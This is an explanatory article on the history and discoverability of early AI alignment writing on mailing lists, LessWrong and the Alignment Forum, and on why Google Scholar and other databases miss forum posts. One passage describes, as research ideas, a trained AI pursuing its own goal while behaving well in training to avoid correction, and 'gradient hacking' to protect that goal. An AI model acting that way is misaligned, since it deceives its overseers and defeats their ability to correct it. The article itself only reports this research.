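# Finding alignment ideas scattered across blogs, forums and wikis

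## Where were alignment ideas written down, and what does it take to find them?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to understand and pursue the goals their developers intended, rather than a stand-in for those goals. Research on it ranges from pure mathematics about how an ideal agent should make choices to experiments on language models in everyday use.

A good deal of early alignment theory never reached a library. A small group of people debated it between about 2000 and 2018 on mailing lists, group blogs, forums, a wiki and their own websites. Much of that writing is still online, and anyone with the link can read it. The problem is discoverability, the likelihood that someone who needs an idea will find it without knowing where its author put it.

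### Mailing lists, blogs and forums, 2000–2018

The story starts on Extropians, a 1990s mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by one of its readers, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued there that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" above what they already know. Yudkowsky then started a separate list, SL4, for the most shocking material, at level four. Its first email went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. By October, Yudkowsky's *Re: 'friendly AI' research* had reported an exchange on SL4 about "Friendly AI", an early name for much of what researchers now call alignment.

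Some SL4 posts were serious theory. In spring 2004, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a powerful AI should take its direction from what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. A list member, Michael Roy Ames, took this to mean that the AI would use humanity's wishes as data. Yudkowsky disagreed, and made his whole argument in an email reply of a few paragraphs, *Re: Collective Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). He argued that people do not behave as if they were maximizing a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes), so there is no such function for an AI to copy. The AI should therefore ask what an extrapolated humankind would *decide*, and what humankind would want is only a special case of that.

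In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human error and how to reduce it. LessWrong, a community blog and forum, grew out of it in 2009, with Yudkowsky's old posts as its seed material. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* gives February as the month, while a page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives early March. (The community's own histories are shaky on dates. The LessWrong page also puts the creation of SL4 "around 2001", by which time the list was about a year old.)

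LessWrong was busiest from 2011 to 2013, but updateless decision theory appeared there earlier. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had written on Extropians and SL4, introduced it in a post in August 2009. In this theory, an agent acts on the plan it would have chosen before learning which situation it was in. The post had drawn 142 comments by early 2018, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Six months after the first post, Dai posted a repair to the theory, with "Fixing a Bug in UDT1" in the title. The theory, the objections and the repair are spread over two posts and their comment threads, whereas a philosopher might have put them in one article.

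Around 2013, according to LessWrong, prominent contributors left for their own blogs, where they did not have to ask whether a subject was allowed. Activity on the forum fell to a low in 2016–17. One of the most important personal blogs for alignment belonged to Paul Christiano, who wrote on Medium about "AI control" with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. His posts were published in at least three places. Besides Medium, they went onto Arbital, a wiki-like explanation site active from about 2015 to 2017. Arbital's copy of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* survives on a volunteer mirror and lists pieces such as "Approval directed agents" and "The steering problem". Another copy is now on the Alignment Forum as a wikitag, a page that explains a concept and can also list related posts, with 41 further pages beneath it.

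The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped to start as the Singularity Institute, wanted a separate site for mathematical discussion. *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced that the site was open to the public in March 2015, after several months of private use. Many of its early users came from LessWrong or from a closed email group on decision theory, according to *Welcome, new contributors!*, so outsiders could not read some of the earlier discussion. A comment in *New forum for MIRI research* gives another reason for a separate site, which is that academics whom MIRI's people had sent to LessWrong wondered why its users were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter alongside decision theory.

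The last move came after Oliver Habryka and a full-time team took over LessWrong in 2017 and rebuilt its software (*A brief history of LessWrong*). According to *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, they judged the Agent Foundations Forum hard to maintain, hard for newcomers and too close to a single school of thought, and they began testing a replacement in July 2018. Habryka (2018) officially launched it on 29 October with *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. Only invited members could post there directly. Everything they posted also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment, and members could promote good LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum. The two sites share a database, so the same text routinely has a URL on each.

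### Why a forum and not a journal

The founders of the Alignment Forum wrote in a launch statement, reproduced on the EA Forum, that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal. An online forum now seemed more promising to them because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". Their later guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, lists advantages of a forum, including immediate publication, quality ratings by many readers (which the founders equate with peer review) and links that are easy to share. It also describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had yet to settle on shared problems and methods, and invites posts about anything a person might raise with a colleague in the lab.

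The stated hope in the same guide is that the forum will become the field's "archive and library", but most of the advantages the founders listed help with fast conversation rather than archiving. The guide points readers looking for old work to a ranking of top posts and a page of concepts sorted by topic. Early users do not seem to have been pressing for more. When the founders asked 34 of them to rate how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from one to five, new theoretical research averaged 4.4 and attempts to package or summarize earlier research averaged 3.7. This was a small group of invited specialists, and 3.7 still shows clear interest in such summaries.

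Speed had been an argument for years before that. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute (SIAI) in 2011, explained in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that after working out the core ideas of a journal article, an author spends dozens of hours on tweaks, time that could have gone into new safety strategies. He also believed that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts, or the drafts on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's website, than read the journals. His earlier post, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, also lists reviewer bias and an aversion to novelty as obstacles to publishing. Muehlhauser may well have been right about readership, but the number of people who read a piece when it is new is little guide to who could find it ten years later.

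It was also unclear which journal would have taken the work. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, who are setting up a peer-reviewed journal for the field, argue in *An Alignment Journal* that it still lacks a suitable venue. They say careful conceptual work often deserves a stricter assessment than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine-learning conference, for instance because it does not improve a score on a widely accepted benchmark. They are not neutral, since they have a journal to promote, but the type of work they describe matches what was posted on the forums.

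Much of this writing was also unfinished. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal opens with a notice that the text should stay current until late June, "when I plan to have an unexpected insight". A later note says that the insight took two days. A journal would probably have been too slow for updates like these.

People inside the community saw the drawbacks of writing this way. *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* argued that an outsider with a simple question, such as why one should not just program an AI to maximize human happiness, had to read dozens of interdependent posts with unfamiliar vocabulary. It argued that a short, well-cited article in ordinary academic language would have saved everybody time.

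### Four conditions for finding an idea

Four conditions affect whether a stranger can find one of these pieces: the page still exists, a search service has indexed it, the searcher's words match the author's, and other documents refer to it. A piece can meet any one of the last three conditions without meeting the other two.

To be found, a document must first still exist, and web pages disappear. Links break as pages move, change or vanish, a problem called link rot, and a site that closes can break thousands of them in a day. When the Agent Foundations Forum shut down, Habryka and colleagues avoided this by importing its posts and arranging for the old addresses to lead to the new ones. Academic publishers guard against link rot by registering a permanent identifier, called a DOI, for each document. If the document's web address changes, the publisher updates the record so that the DOI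 still leads to the right place. Blog posts usually have no DOI, so their links depend on someone continuing to pay for the domain.

An archive can be online and still be hard to read. In August 2021 the alignment researcher Richard Ngo (2021), in *SL4 in more legible format*, offered to pay someone for a more readable copy of the online SL4 archive, such as a single file. The messages were spread over so many separate pages that reading through them was a chore.

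A search service indexes a document by recording its title, author, date and text so that queries can return it. Yudkowsky's message on wanting and deciding opens in any browser, but a scholarly search can return it only if the service has indexed it. General web search engines index almost any page they can reach. Academic services are more selective and rely heavily on citation metadata, the machine-readable labels in a page's code that give its title, author and date. Journal websites routinely supply these labels.

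Even when a page is indexed, a search can miss it because the searcher and the author use different words for the same idea. This problem is called vocabulary mismatch. In January 1999, Wei Dai sent a mailing list what seems to be the first statement of UDASSA, a proposal about how likely one is to be any particular observer. Nobody had coined the name yet, so a search for "UDASSA" won't match the message.

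The whole field has the same problem on a larger scale. Yudkowsky wrote about "Friendly AI" and Christiano about "AI control". Christiano (2016) sorted out the terms in a November post, *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*. A student who searches for "alignment" today will find later work more easily than earlier work, regardless of quality.

Readers can also find a document without searching for it, by following references from other documents. Scholars trace an idea backwards through an article's references and forwards through the later articles that cite it. This network of citations is called the citation graph. Wei Dai's work is again an example. In 1998, Dai published "b-money", a proposal for electronic cash, as a plain text file. It is easy to find because the paper that introduced bitcoin cites it. Readers can follow that citation without guessing the right search terms, even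 though the file never appeared in a journal.

A reader can find a page only if it still exists or someone kept a copy. There are then two ways to reach it. Search requires the page to be indexed and to contain words that match the query, while following a reference requires only the reference and a working link. A reader can therefore use one route when the other fails. For example, a search for the 1999 message's modern name fails, but the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* leads directly to it.

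That timeline also shows how incomplete the second route can be. Its compiler mainly listed discussions that Dai had started, and warned that this would probably miss substantive messages in threads started by other people, because finding them would have taken much more time. The UDASSA message is a reply that Dai sent a week into a discussion Dai had started. It has a separate entry presumably because somebody already knew that it mattered.

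## How much alignment reasoning appeared outside academic papers?

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough attempt to count this writing. The team tried to gather the field's output into one machine-readable dataset because newcomers had trouble working out what already existed. They first counted about three times as many alignment texts on the Alignment Forum as on arXiv, where AI researchers post preprints (papers that go online before peer review, or without it). Their own later check did not support that ratio, and it has probably reversed since then. Their other main finding, that theory appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, is better supported.

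### What the 2022 team collected

On 21 March 2022, the team copied every LessWrong and Alignment Forum post they could reach through GreaterWrong, an alternative viewer for the two sites, except event announcements. They chose arXiv papers by hand, starting with a 2020 bibliography by Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel. They added papers from two other reading lists and a newsletter, along with some they had found themselves, and removed anything that was not about alignment. They also downloaded blogs, exported three wikis, converted books and PDF reports to plain text, and hired contractors to clean up machine transcripts of talks.

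| Kind of text | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Pages from blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| Papers on arXiv | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Papers and reports published elsewhere | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

The wiki entries consist of 223 from Arbital, 227 from LessWrong's concept pages and 132 from Stampy, a question-and-answer site about AI risk. The table has 6,062 items in total. Papers on arXiv make up 12% of them, or 18% with the papers and reports from elsewhere.

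The dataset does not show that 82% of alignment reasoning was informal, because the team picked 14 blogs and websites it considered relevant and kept every page, whatever the topic. Of the 1,326 blog pages, more than half came from MIRI's own site, which supplied 479, and Qualia Computing, a blog mostly about consciousness, which supplied 278. Some work was also counted more than once. The newsletter entries summarize articles that often have their own place in the dataset, and Kirchner and colleagues note that authors often cross-posted or announced their blog posts and reports on the Alignment Forum.

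Other choices lower the count. The team treated 28,252 LessWrong posts as a baseline for comparison rather than as alignment research, so the 2,138 excludes any LessWrong post about alignment that nobody had promoted to the Alignment Forum. A later dataset, StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, includes selected LessWrong posts. The table also excludes comments.

For the rest of their analysis, the team used only the 2,845 texts from the Alignment Forum and arXiv. These were the two largest sources that did not mostly repeat each other, and their format was regular enough for a program to process. The two platforms' output grew from fewer than 20 texts a year before 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. Most contributors wrote fewer than five texts, while six wrote more than 60 each.

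### Theory on the forum, applied work on arXiv

To see what the texts were about, Kirchner and colleagues used SPECTER, an embedding model trained on scientific papers and the citations between them. SPECTER turns a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used each post's first two to five paragraphs instead.

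They then ran k-means, a standard method that divides texts into a chosen number of groups so that each text is as close as possible to its group's average. They chose five groups and acknowledged that the number was partly a matter of judgment. To name the groups, they looked at who wrote most in each, then checked the names against recurring words.

| Cluster | Subject | Texts | Mostly published on |
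|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | Learning what people want and stopping AI from acting against it | 670 | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and error | 567 | arXiv |
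| AI governance | Politics, economics and institutions | 383 | Alignment Forum |

(The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the 2,845 texts the team had from the two sources. The paper gives no reason for the difference, so the sizes are best read as approximate.)

The foundations cluster is the largest and oldest, and Kirchner and colleagues found that a handful of people wrote a disproportionate share. Stuart Armstrong wrote or co-wrote 154 of its texts, Scott Garrabrant 95 and Abram Demski 94. In the agent cluster, the most frequent author is Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher who publishes through the usual academic channels. Only Armstrong ranks among the top five authors in four of the five clusters. Someone who knew the field only through machine-learning papers could have read much of Levine's work without coming across Garrabrant or Demski.

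The apparent concentration of theory on the forum may be partly a result of the method. Abstracts and the opening paragraphs of forum posts differ in style, and the embedding may have picked up that difference as well as the difference in subject. The team saw texts from the two sources tending towards different regions of their map, although the regions blended into each other. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the clusters have recognizably different authors and the embedding never saw the authors' names.

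### Was the forum really three times larger?

The comparison of 2,138 posts with 707 papers has a serious flaw, which Kirchner and colleagues noticed themselves. It undercounts recent papers, because they started from a 2020 bibliography and their additions by hand did not keep up with later publications. As a result, their graph showed a steep drop in arXiv papers after 2019 that did not actually happen, while forum posts kept climbing.

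To find the missing papers, the team trained a classifier to score how closely each paper resembles alignment research. The positive examples were the 707 papers on the list, and the negative examples were 1,679 papers that those 707 cited but that were not on the list. The team trained the classifier on 80% of the examples and tested it on the other 20%, where it reached an AUC of 0.75. This means that, given a random listed paper and a random paper that was only cited, the classifier scores the listed one higher 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random scoring.

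The team then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those above 75%, a cutoff they chose by looking at how forum posts scored and inspecting individual papers. This added 4,621 papers. With them included, arXiv's output rose as fast as the forum's. The combined list has as many as 5,328 papers, or about two and a half for every forum post, which reverses the headline ratio.

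The count of 4,621 papers depends on the classifier's accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call its performance good, and it did reliably reject 1,000 papers on quantum physics, but quantum physics is easy to tell apart from alignment. Ordinary AI papers are harder, and the artificial intelligence section is full of them. If, for illustration, that section held 50,000 irrelevant papers and the classifier wrongly accepted 5% of them, it would add 2,500 false alignment papers. The team did not publish an error rate for the papers they added. However, some of the "negative" training examples were probably alignment papers that the bibliographies had missed, in which case the test score understates the classifier's accuracy.

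In early 2022, arXiv had more than 707 alignment papers and probably fewer than about 5,300. That range is too wide to tell whether the forum or arXiv had more.

A post and a paper are also not equal units. Posts on the Alignment Forum mostly had one author or a small team, while some of the arXiv papers had more than 60 authors. Part of this difference comes from the forum's software, since not every user could add co-authors until 2019. A paper normally states a question, deals with earlier work and reports a finished result. A post can do all that, or it can just fix one mistake in an earlier post. Wei Dai's first post on updateless decision theory and the later post repairing it would count as two items. Counting words would be fairer in some ways, but it would give more weight to people who edit less.

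### Counts since 2022

More recent counts also show that the number of papers has risen sharply. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, used a language model to sort 55,794 accepted papers from the three largest machine-learning conferences by title and abstract. The model classed 9 papers from 2019 as AI safety, 101 from 2023 and 744 from 2025. The figure for 2026 was already 999 with one of the three conferences still to come. Silva (2026) ran a similar analysis of ten conferences in *Whose Safety?*, which argues that safety research neglects harm to Black people, and found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025.

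Preprints show the same growth on a larger scale. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field, a keyword search of arXiv found 351 safety papers from 2021, 890 from 2023 and 3,813 from 2025, counting each paper once.

All of these figures depend heavily on the definition of safety used. The broadest definition here comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University. For *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO analysts trained a model on a deliberately broad definition and arrived at a total of about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023. Most of those articles would have had little relevance to the people debating decision theory on LessWrong.

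None of these teams counted forum posts by the same method, so nobody has properly repeated the 2022 comparison, but a rough check is possible. *lesswrong 260509*, a May 2026 copy of LessWrong's public posts, contains 45,933 posts. Excluding event announcements, as the 2022 team did, leaves 43,838, about 15,600 more than in March 2022. LessWrong has therefore gained roughly 3,800 posts a year on all subjects, including politics, self-improvement and people's personal lives. The keyword search found about that many safety preprints in 2025 alone, so nearly every LessWrong post that year would have had to be about alignment for the forum to match arXiv. The two numbers come from different methods, and posting in 2025 may have been above the four-year average, but the realistic share of posts about alignment is so far below that level that the forum could not have had a three-to-one lead by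 2025.

Most of the new papers, though, cover different topics from the early forum. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference count, 657 are on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and 457 are on alignment training. Only 27, a little over 1%, are on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealized agents, which was a major topic on the early forum.

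The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, gives theory a somewhat larger place. It drew on all Alignment Forum posts as well as arXiv papers about alignment. The nine research programs it lists under theory have 65 outputs for the year, or about 8% of some 800 links. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack current models to see what they do, has 57 under one heading. The review does not separate posts from papers, and some work appears under more than one program, so the 8% is only a rough guide. Its compilers write on the *Methodology* page that they try to include early-stage ideas but "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", by which they mean things one could write a paper about. They may therefore have gone through every forum post but mostly kept those that resemble papers.

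The history that reports the keyword counts also lists major events in the field. Foundations and strategy make up 67% of its entries for 2005–2013 and 6% for 2024–2026, but these shares are hard to compare because the first period has only nine events and the list is much more detailed for recent years. The keyword search also undercounts early work on agent foundations, which hardly appears in it before 2024 because the name is newer than the work.

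The academic literature has grown enormously without absorbing much of the older theory. The usual ways of counting safety research leave that theory out, so someone relying on them today could easily miss that it exists. For example, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its compiler started from about 350 papers, collected everything that cited at least three of them, and admits that this method under-represents blog posts.

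Academics who know about the forums also leave them out of their reviews. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) observe that the latest safety research often appears in preprints and blog posts, citing Kirchner and colleagues. They added preprints to their collection of peer-reviewed work, reaching 1,780 papers, but did not add blog posts. Their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum while describing them as central platforms. This is reasonable, because peer review gives a clear rule about what to include and forums offer nothing comparable. But a student who starts from these reviews will miss much of the field's early theory.

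### Where five ideas first appeared

Totals cannot tell us how long an idea waited for a paper, or whether it ever got one. Individual cases vary a good deal.

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory on LessWrong in August 2009. Researchers at MIRI discussed it in technical papers in the mid-2010s and cited Dai's post as the source. In October 2017, eight years after Dai's post, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares released a paper for academic philosophers on a close relative of the theory, "functional decision theory". Because functional decision theory has a different name and its own argument, writers who mean updateless decision theory specifically still have to cite a blog post.

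Paul Christiano's work followed a more conventional path. In late 2014 he described approval-directed agents on Medium. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after long thought. The difficulty is how a human could rate the actions of a system much more capable than any human. Christiano's answer, developed in further posts, became known as iterated amplification. A person works on a hard question with the help of several copies of the current AI, the next AI learns to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats. In October 2018, nearly four years after the first post, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published a paper that tested amplification on simple algorithmic tasks. Machine-learning researchers can now cite the paper for the training method, but much of the reasoning about why one might want an approval-directed agent is still in the posts.

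Gradient hacking was discussed more fully in a forum post than in the paper that preceded it. In June 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published *Risks from learned optimization*, which described how a trained system might pursue a goal of its own while behaving well in training to avoid correction. That October, Hubinger discussed a further possibility in an Alignment Forum post under the name "gradient hacking", in which the system deliberately influences how training changes it, for instance to protect its goal. The paper provides the background for this idea but doesn't use the term.

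The logit lens was introduced in a blog post that has become a normal scholarly reference. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces a prediction of the next word. In August 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, showed on LessWrong that applying the model's final step to earlier layers reveals how the prediction develops. Nora Belrose and colleagues published an improved version, the "tuned lens", in March 2023. They cited nostalgebraist's post for the original, as other interpretability researchers do. Academics may have adopted the technique easily because it is practical. It also helped that the method had a distinctive name from the start and that anyone with a copy of the model could try it.

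UDASSA began in Wei Dai's mailing-list reply of January 1999. Ideas from threads are the hardest to include in any count, because people count posts and papers. Yet in the 2026 copy of LessWrong, comments contain more text than posts, at about 96 million words against 61 million. The 906,338 comments average 106 words each, and the posts average 1,324. Most of those comments have nothing to do with alignment, many are only a line or two long, and Dai's message would not have stood out among them.

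## Why do academic search and citation tools miss forum posts?

Google Scholar lists some forum posts but misses others, and nobody outside Google can fully explain which ones it includes. Slattery (2022), in *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts*, reported finding them while searching for new behavioural-science research. A commenter replied that Alignment Forum posts had been visible there "for some time". Even when Scholar lists a post, the entry may have the wrong title. Most other academic databases take their records from publishers, preprint servers and DOI registries, and a forum normally supplies nothing to any of these.

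### How a post gets into Google Scholar

Academic search and citation tools process pages automatically in roughly four steps: they fetch the page, classify it as scholarly or not, extract the title, author and date, and match references. Nostalgebraist's LessWrong post on the logit lens is a useful test case because formal papers cite it.

A crawler fetches pages by following links and saves what it finds. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* recommend that every article be within ten plain links of the homepage, and warn that navigation built in JavaScript can hide pages from the crawler. Readers must also be able to see the full text or an abstract without signing in. The logit lens post almost certainly meets these conditions, because LessWrong posts appear in ordinary Google searches and Scholar's crawler works in much the same way.

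It is harder to predict whether Google will judge a site scholarly. Google Scholar's guidelines require a website to "consist primarily of scholarly articles", which include technical reports, drafts and preprints but not news, editorials or book reviews. Google evidently does not apply this rule literally, since Scholar includes at least one EA Forum post. A literal reading would exclude LessWrong, where people also post about politics and their personal lives. The Alignment Forum has a better case because it accepts only alignment research, so Scholar might list a post at its Alignment Forum address and ignore the same text on LessWrong.

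Next, the software needs a title, at least one author and a year. A page can supply these reliably through three metadata labels, "citation_title", "citation_author" and "citation_publication_date". If any of the three is missing, Scholar ignores the others and guesses from the layout. It takes the largest text at the top as the title and looks right beside it for authors, in type slightly smaller than the title but larger than the body text. Google Scholar says that this cannot be fully accurate and that a wrong guess can keep a paper out. A LessWrong page has a large title, but the author's username is usually in small type beside the date and the number of comments. Without the labels, Scholar could easily find the wrong author for the logit lens post, or none.

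Scholar matches references last. When a paper cites the logit lens post, Scholar tries to match that reference to its own record of the post. If the record has the wrong title or author, the match fails and the post loses the citation. The lost citation also affects search results, because citation counts are an important part of how Scholar ranks them, according to Google Scholar's *Publisher Support*.

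Scholar may also miss the references a post makes to earlier work. Its software looks for a section with a standard heading such as "References", containing numbered, formally written citations without commentary. Forum writers mostly just link to things mid-sentence, and the guidelines give no sign that Scholar counts those links. This is probably the biggest loss for forum writing, even when Scholar has indexed the page correctly. The logit lens post at least has citations from papers. Wei Dai's February 2010 repair to updateless decision theory builds directly on Dai's post of the previous August, but a link between two posts adds nothing to the earlier one's citation count. A post that fifty other posts discuss and no paper cites would appear in Scholar as uncited.

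### The EA Forum and gwern.net

Slattery searched Scholar for "effective altruism" and could not work out why it returned posts under the wrong titles, or why one post came first. A commenter called DAOMaxi, who reported more than ten years' experience in search-engine optimization, blamed the missing metadata. DAOMaxi also restricted a search to the forum's domain and found that Scholar listed only about 48 of its pages.

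That number is weak evidence, and the true figure could have been well above or below 48. Google Scholar warns that this kind of search leaves out some copies and usually estimates the total from a small fraction of the index. To check a site's coverage, it recommends searching for several dozen titles one at a time, which nobody in the thread reported doing.

The commenters also disagreed about how the posts had got in. DAOMaxi thought Google could recognize scholarly writing and counted ordinary web links as citations. Counting links would explain the odd top result, but it fits badly with Google's own account of how it finds references. Another commenter thought Google had found the posts because academics, including the commenter, had cited EA Forum posts in their papers. This could account for some of the listings, since Scholar also creates bare entries for works it finds only in other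 people's reference lists.

JP Addison, one of the forum's developers, then considered adding the metadata but worried that labelling every post as a scholarly article would look like spam, since most of the forum's content was not academic. Selecting posts by hand would be tedious and probably miss many of the academic ones. DAOMaxi recommended labelling everything and was more than 90% confident that Google would ignore whatever it did not want, but had no source. The written rule about primarily scholarly websites gave Addison reason to hesitate.

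By 13 November 2022 Addison had written the code and was willing to deploy it. The thread ends the next day without confirmation that the labels had gone live, and nobody posted a second count. DAOMaxi expected more posts to appear within one to three months, but according to Google Scholar, corrections to papers it already lists usually take six to nine. Even with a prompt change, the wrong titles could have lasted until the middle of 2023.

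Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, got a personal website, gwern.net, into Google Scholar by copying labels from the websites of the scientist Michael Nielsen, whose pages were already there. The set includes labels for the title, author, date and full-text address, plus some meant for social networks. Gwern wasn't sure which labels worked. The title, author and date labels are the most likely, because Google requires those three and its guidelines don't mention the full-text label that Gwern used.

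This was not a controlled test. A one-author site of mostly long, researched essays has a better claim to be scholarly than a discussion forum. Gwern also maintains the entries by hand, merging duplicates and checking search results for the name "gwern". Still, the two cases are reasonably consistent. The EA Forum's posts entered Scholar before Addison had added any labels, but some had the wrong titles. The labels may therefore matter more for making entries accurate than for getting pages included.

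### Databases that rely on publishers and registries

Google Scholar is the most open of the large services. The others depend more on someone handing over a record or a PDF.

| Service | How documents get in | Position of a forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Its own crawler and automatic checks | Some get in, unpredictably |
| Semantic Scholar | More than 50 data sources, including a crawler | Unlikely without a PDF |
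| OpenAlex | DOI registries, repositories and PDFs | Needs a DOI or a repository record |
| Crossref | Members register their own documents | Possible as a blog post, if a member registers it |
| Scopus | Expert selection of journals, books and conferences, plus chosen preprint servers | No route |
| Web of Science | Editors' selection of journals, books and conferences | No route |

Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, is the closest to Google's. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how it combines records from publishers, arXiv and other sources with documents from its own crawler. In January 2023, Semantic Scholar held about 205 million papers. Its software extracts the text from each paper's PDF, makes an image of each page to locate paragraphs and figures, and labels words as title,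 author, bibliography and so on. The paper describes no equivalent for ordinary web pages.

Semantic Scholar builds its citation graph by matching each entry in a paper's bibliography, by title and author, to papers already in its database. The tuned lens paper cites a post by nostalgebraist, but if the database has no record of that post, the software can't link the two, even though anyone can read the citation in the PDF.

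OpenAlex, an open catalogue of more than 320 million scholarly works, has the same limitation. OpenAlex's *How it's built* lists inputs including DOI registries, the Internet Archive, thousands of university repositories and more than 50 million PDFs, but no discussion forum. The catalogue's *Work types* lists 25 categories, including library guides and retraction notices but not blog or forum posts, which would have to go under another category.

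OpenAlex's matching rules wouldn't keep a post out, though. According to OpenAlex's *Works Overview*, a record that matches nothing in the catalogue becomes a new work unless it lacks both an identifier and a usable title. The obstacle is getting a record to OpenAlex. One possible way, described in OpenAlex's *Repositories*, is through a standard format called OAI-PMH. About 5,000 repositories publish their records in this format, and OpenAlex checks every one of them daily. A repository joins by emailing OpenAlex the address of its list of records, and the first check collects the whole back catalogue. If LessWrong published such a list and OpenAlex accepted a forum as a repository, years of alignment posts could enter the catalogue within days.

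Crossref is a registry that lists only documents submitted by its members, mostly publishers. For each document, a member registers a DOI along with the title, authors and date, and must make its best efforts to have an outside archive preserve the document. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex both draw on Crossref's records. Crossref's *Scholarly blogs and their place in the research nexus* acknowledges that most blogs have been left out of the scholarly record because they lacked this kind of metadata and archiving.

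Scopus and Web of Science, two subscription databases that many universities use, choose whole publications to index. Elsevier, which owns Scopus, says in *Content policy and selection* that a journal must be peer-reviewed and have an ISSN, the registered number that identifies a periodical, to be eligible. Scopus also covers preprints from selected servers, but only from 2017 onwards, so most early alignment theory would be too old even if the Alignment Forum qualified as a preprint server.

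Web of Science evaluates journals on 28 criteria. Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria* requires external peer review for research articles, a publisher with a physical office address, and the name, institution and country of every author. Nostalgebraist's post would fail all three requirements. The rules are reasonable for a database whose contents are supposed to be vetted, and LessWrong could not satisfy them by adding anything to its pages.

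### Pseudonyms, edits, duplicate addresses and comments

A pseudonym is only a small problem for the more open services. Gwern, for example, is in Scholar under one. Inconsistent names are a bigger problem. An author may use a username on the forum and a legal name in papers, and people citing the post may use either. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex both match partly on authors' names, so they are more likely to miss a link when the name varies. A LessWrong user has suggested telling authors that people are more likely to cite them if their username is their real name.

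An author can edit a post at any time, but Google Scholar may take most of a year to reflect the change, or several years for a very large site. If the author adds an idea's newer name to the title, Scholar searches for that name may still miss the post for months. A citation to the post's URL also doesn't identify which version the citing author read. If the argument has since changed, a later reader may not find the claim that the paper relies on.

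The same post can appear on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong, and LessWrong also offers most of its pages in Markdown, a plain-text format that AI agents can read more easily. This duplication causes few problems in Google Scholar. *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar* explains that Scholar treats very similar files at different addresses as a single work and adds their citations together. Separate entries appear only when this grouping fails. A post can also move without being lost, as long as its old address leads to the new one and its date label still gives the original publication date, not the import date.

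Comments are much harder to index than posts. Google Scholar cannot handle several papers on one page and requires each to have its own address. A comment shares a page with the post and all the other comments, and usually has no title. The comments on Wei Dai's first post about updateless decision theory therefore have no entries of their own. A search that covers the whole page might match a phrase in a comment, but the result would show the post's title and author. OpenAlex would discard a comment's record if it arrived without a title or an identifier.

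### Requests for citation tools on LessWrong

Users have been asking LessWrong to make posts easier to cite since at least 2023. They have asked for the metadata for Google Scholar and for a button that produces a BibTeX entry, a short block of text that reference software can turn into a formatted citation. MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, already had such a button.

A BibTeX button helps people who have already found the post, whereas metadata could help others find it. One commenter on the first request thought the button would be only mildly useful without the metadata. That seems right, though the button might also make citations easier for search services to match if everyone copied the same title and author name from it.

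When a user later raised the matter again, a member of the site's team called the button reasonable and offered to review and accept the code if somebody else wrote it. The team member also suggested adding a PDF export, which the team had almost finished some time before but shelved after running into a technical problem. Commenters also discussed whether to put the Scholar labels on every post or only on those the site's editors had selected. One favored labeling every post, arguing that Scholar already handles hundreds of millions of documents and that an uncited post does no harm.

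Neither discussion produced a finished button or labels on the pages. Ordinary readers can't see the labels, so a site can add them without anybody noticing. In 2022 the EA Forum ran on the same software as LessWrong, so both sites could have switched on Addison's code. Anyone can check a post by opening the page's source code in a browser and searching for "citation_title".

LessWrong isn't the only forum with this problem. One open-access journal published its papers as posts on Discourse, a popular forum program. In *How to add Google Scholar citation meta tags to posts*, its operators asked whether Discourse could produce the citation labels, and were told they would need a custom plugin. Forum software is mostly for conversation, and few of its customers need citation features.

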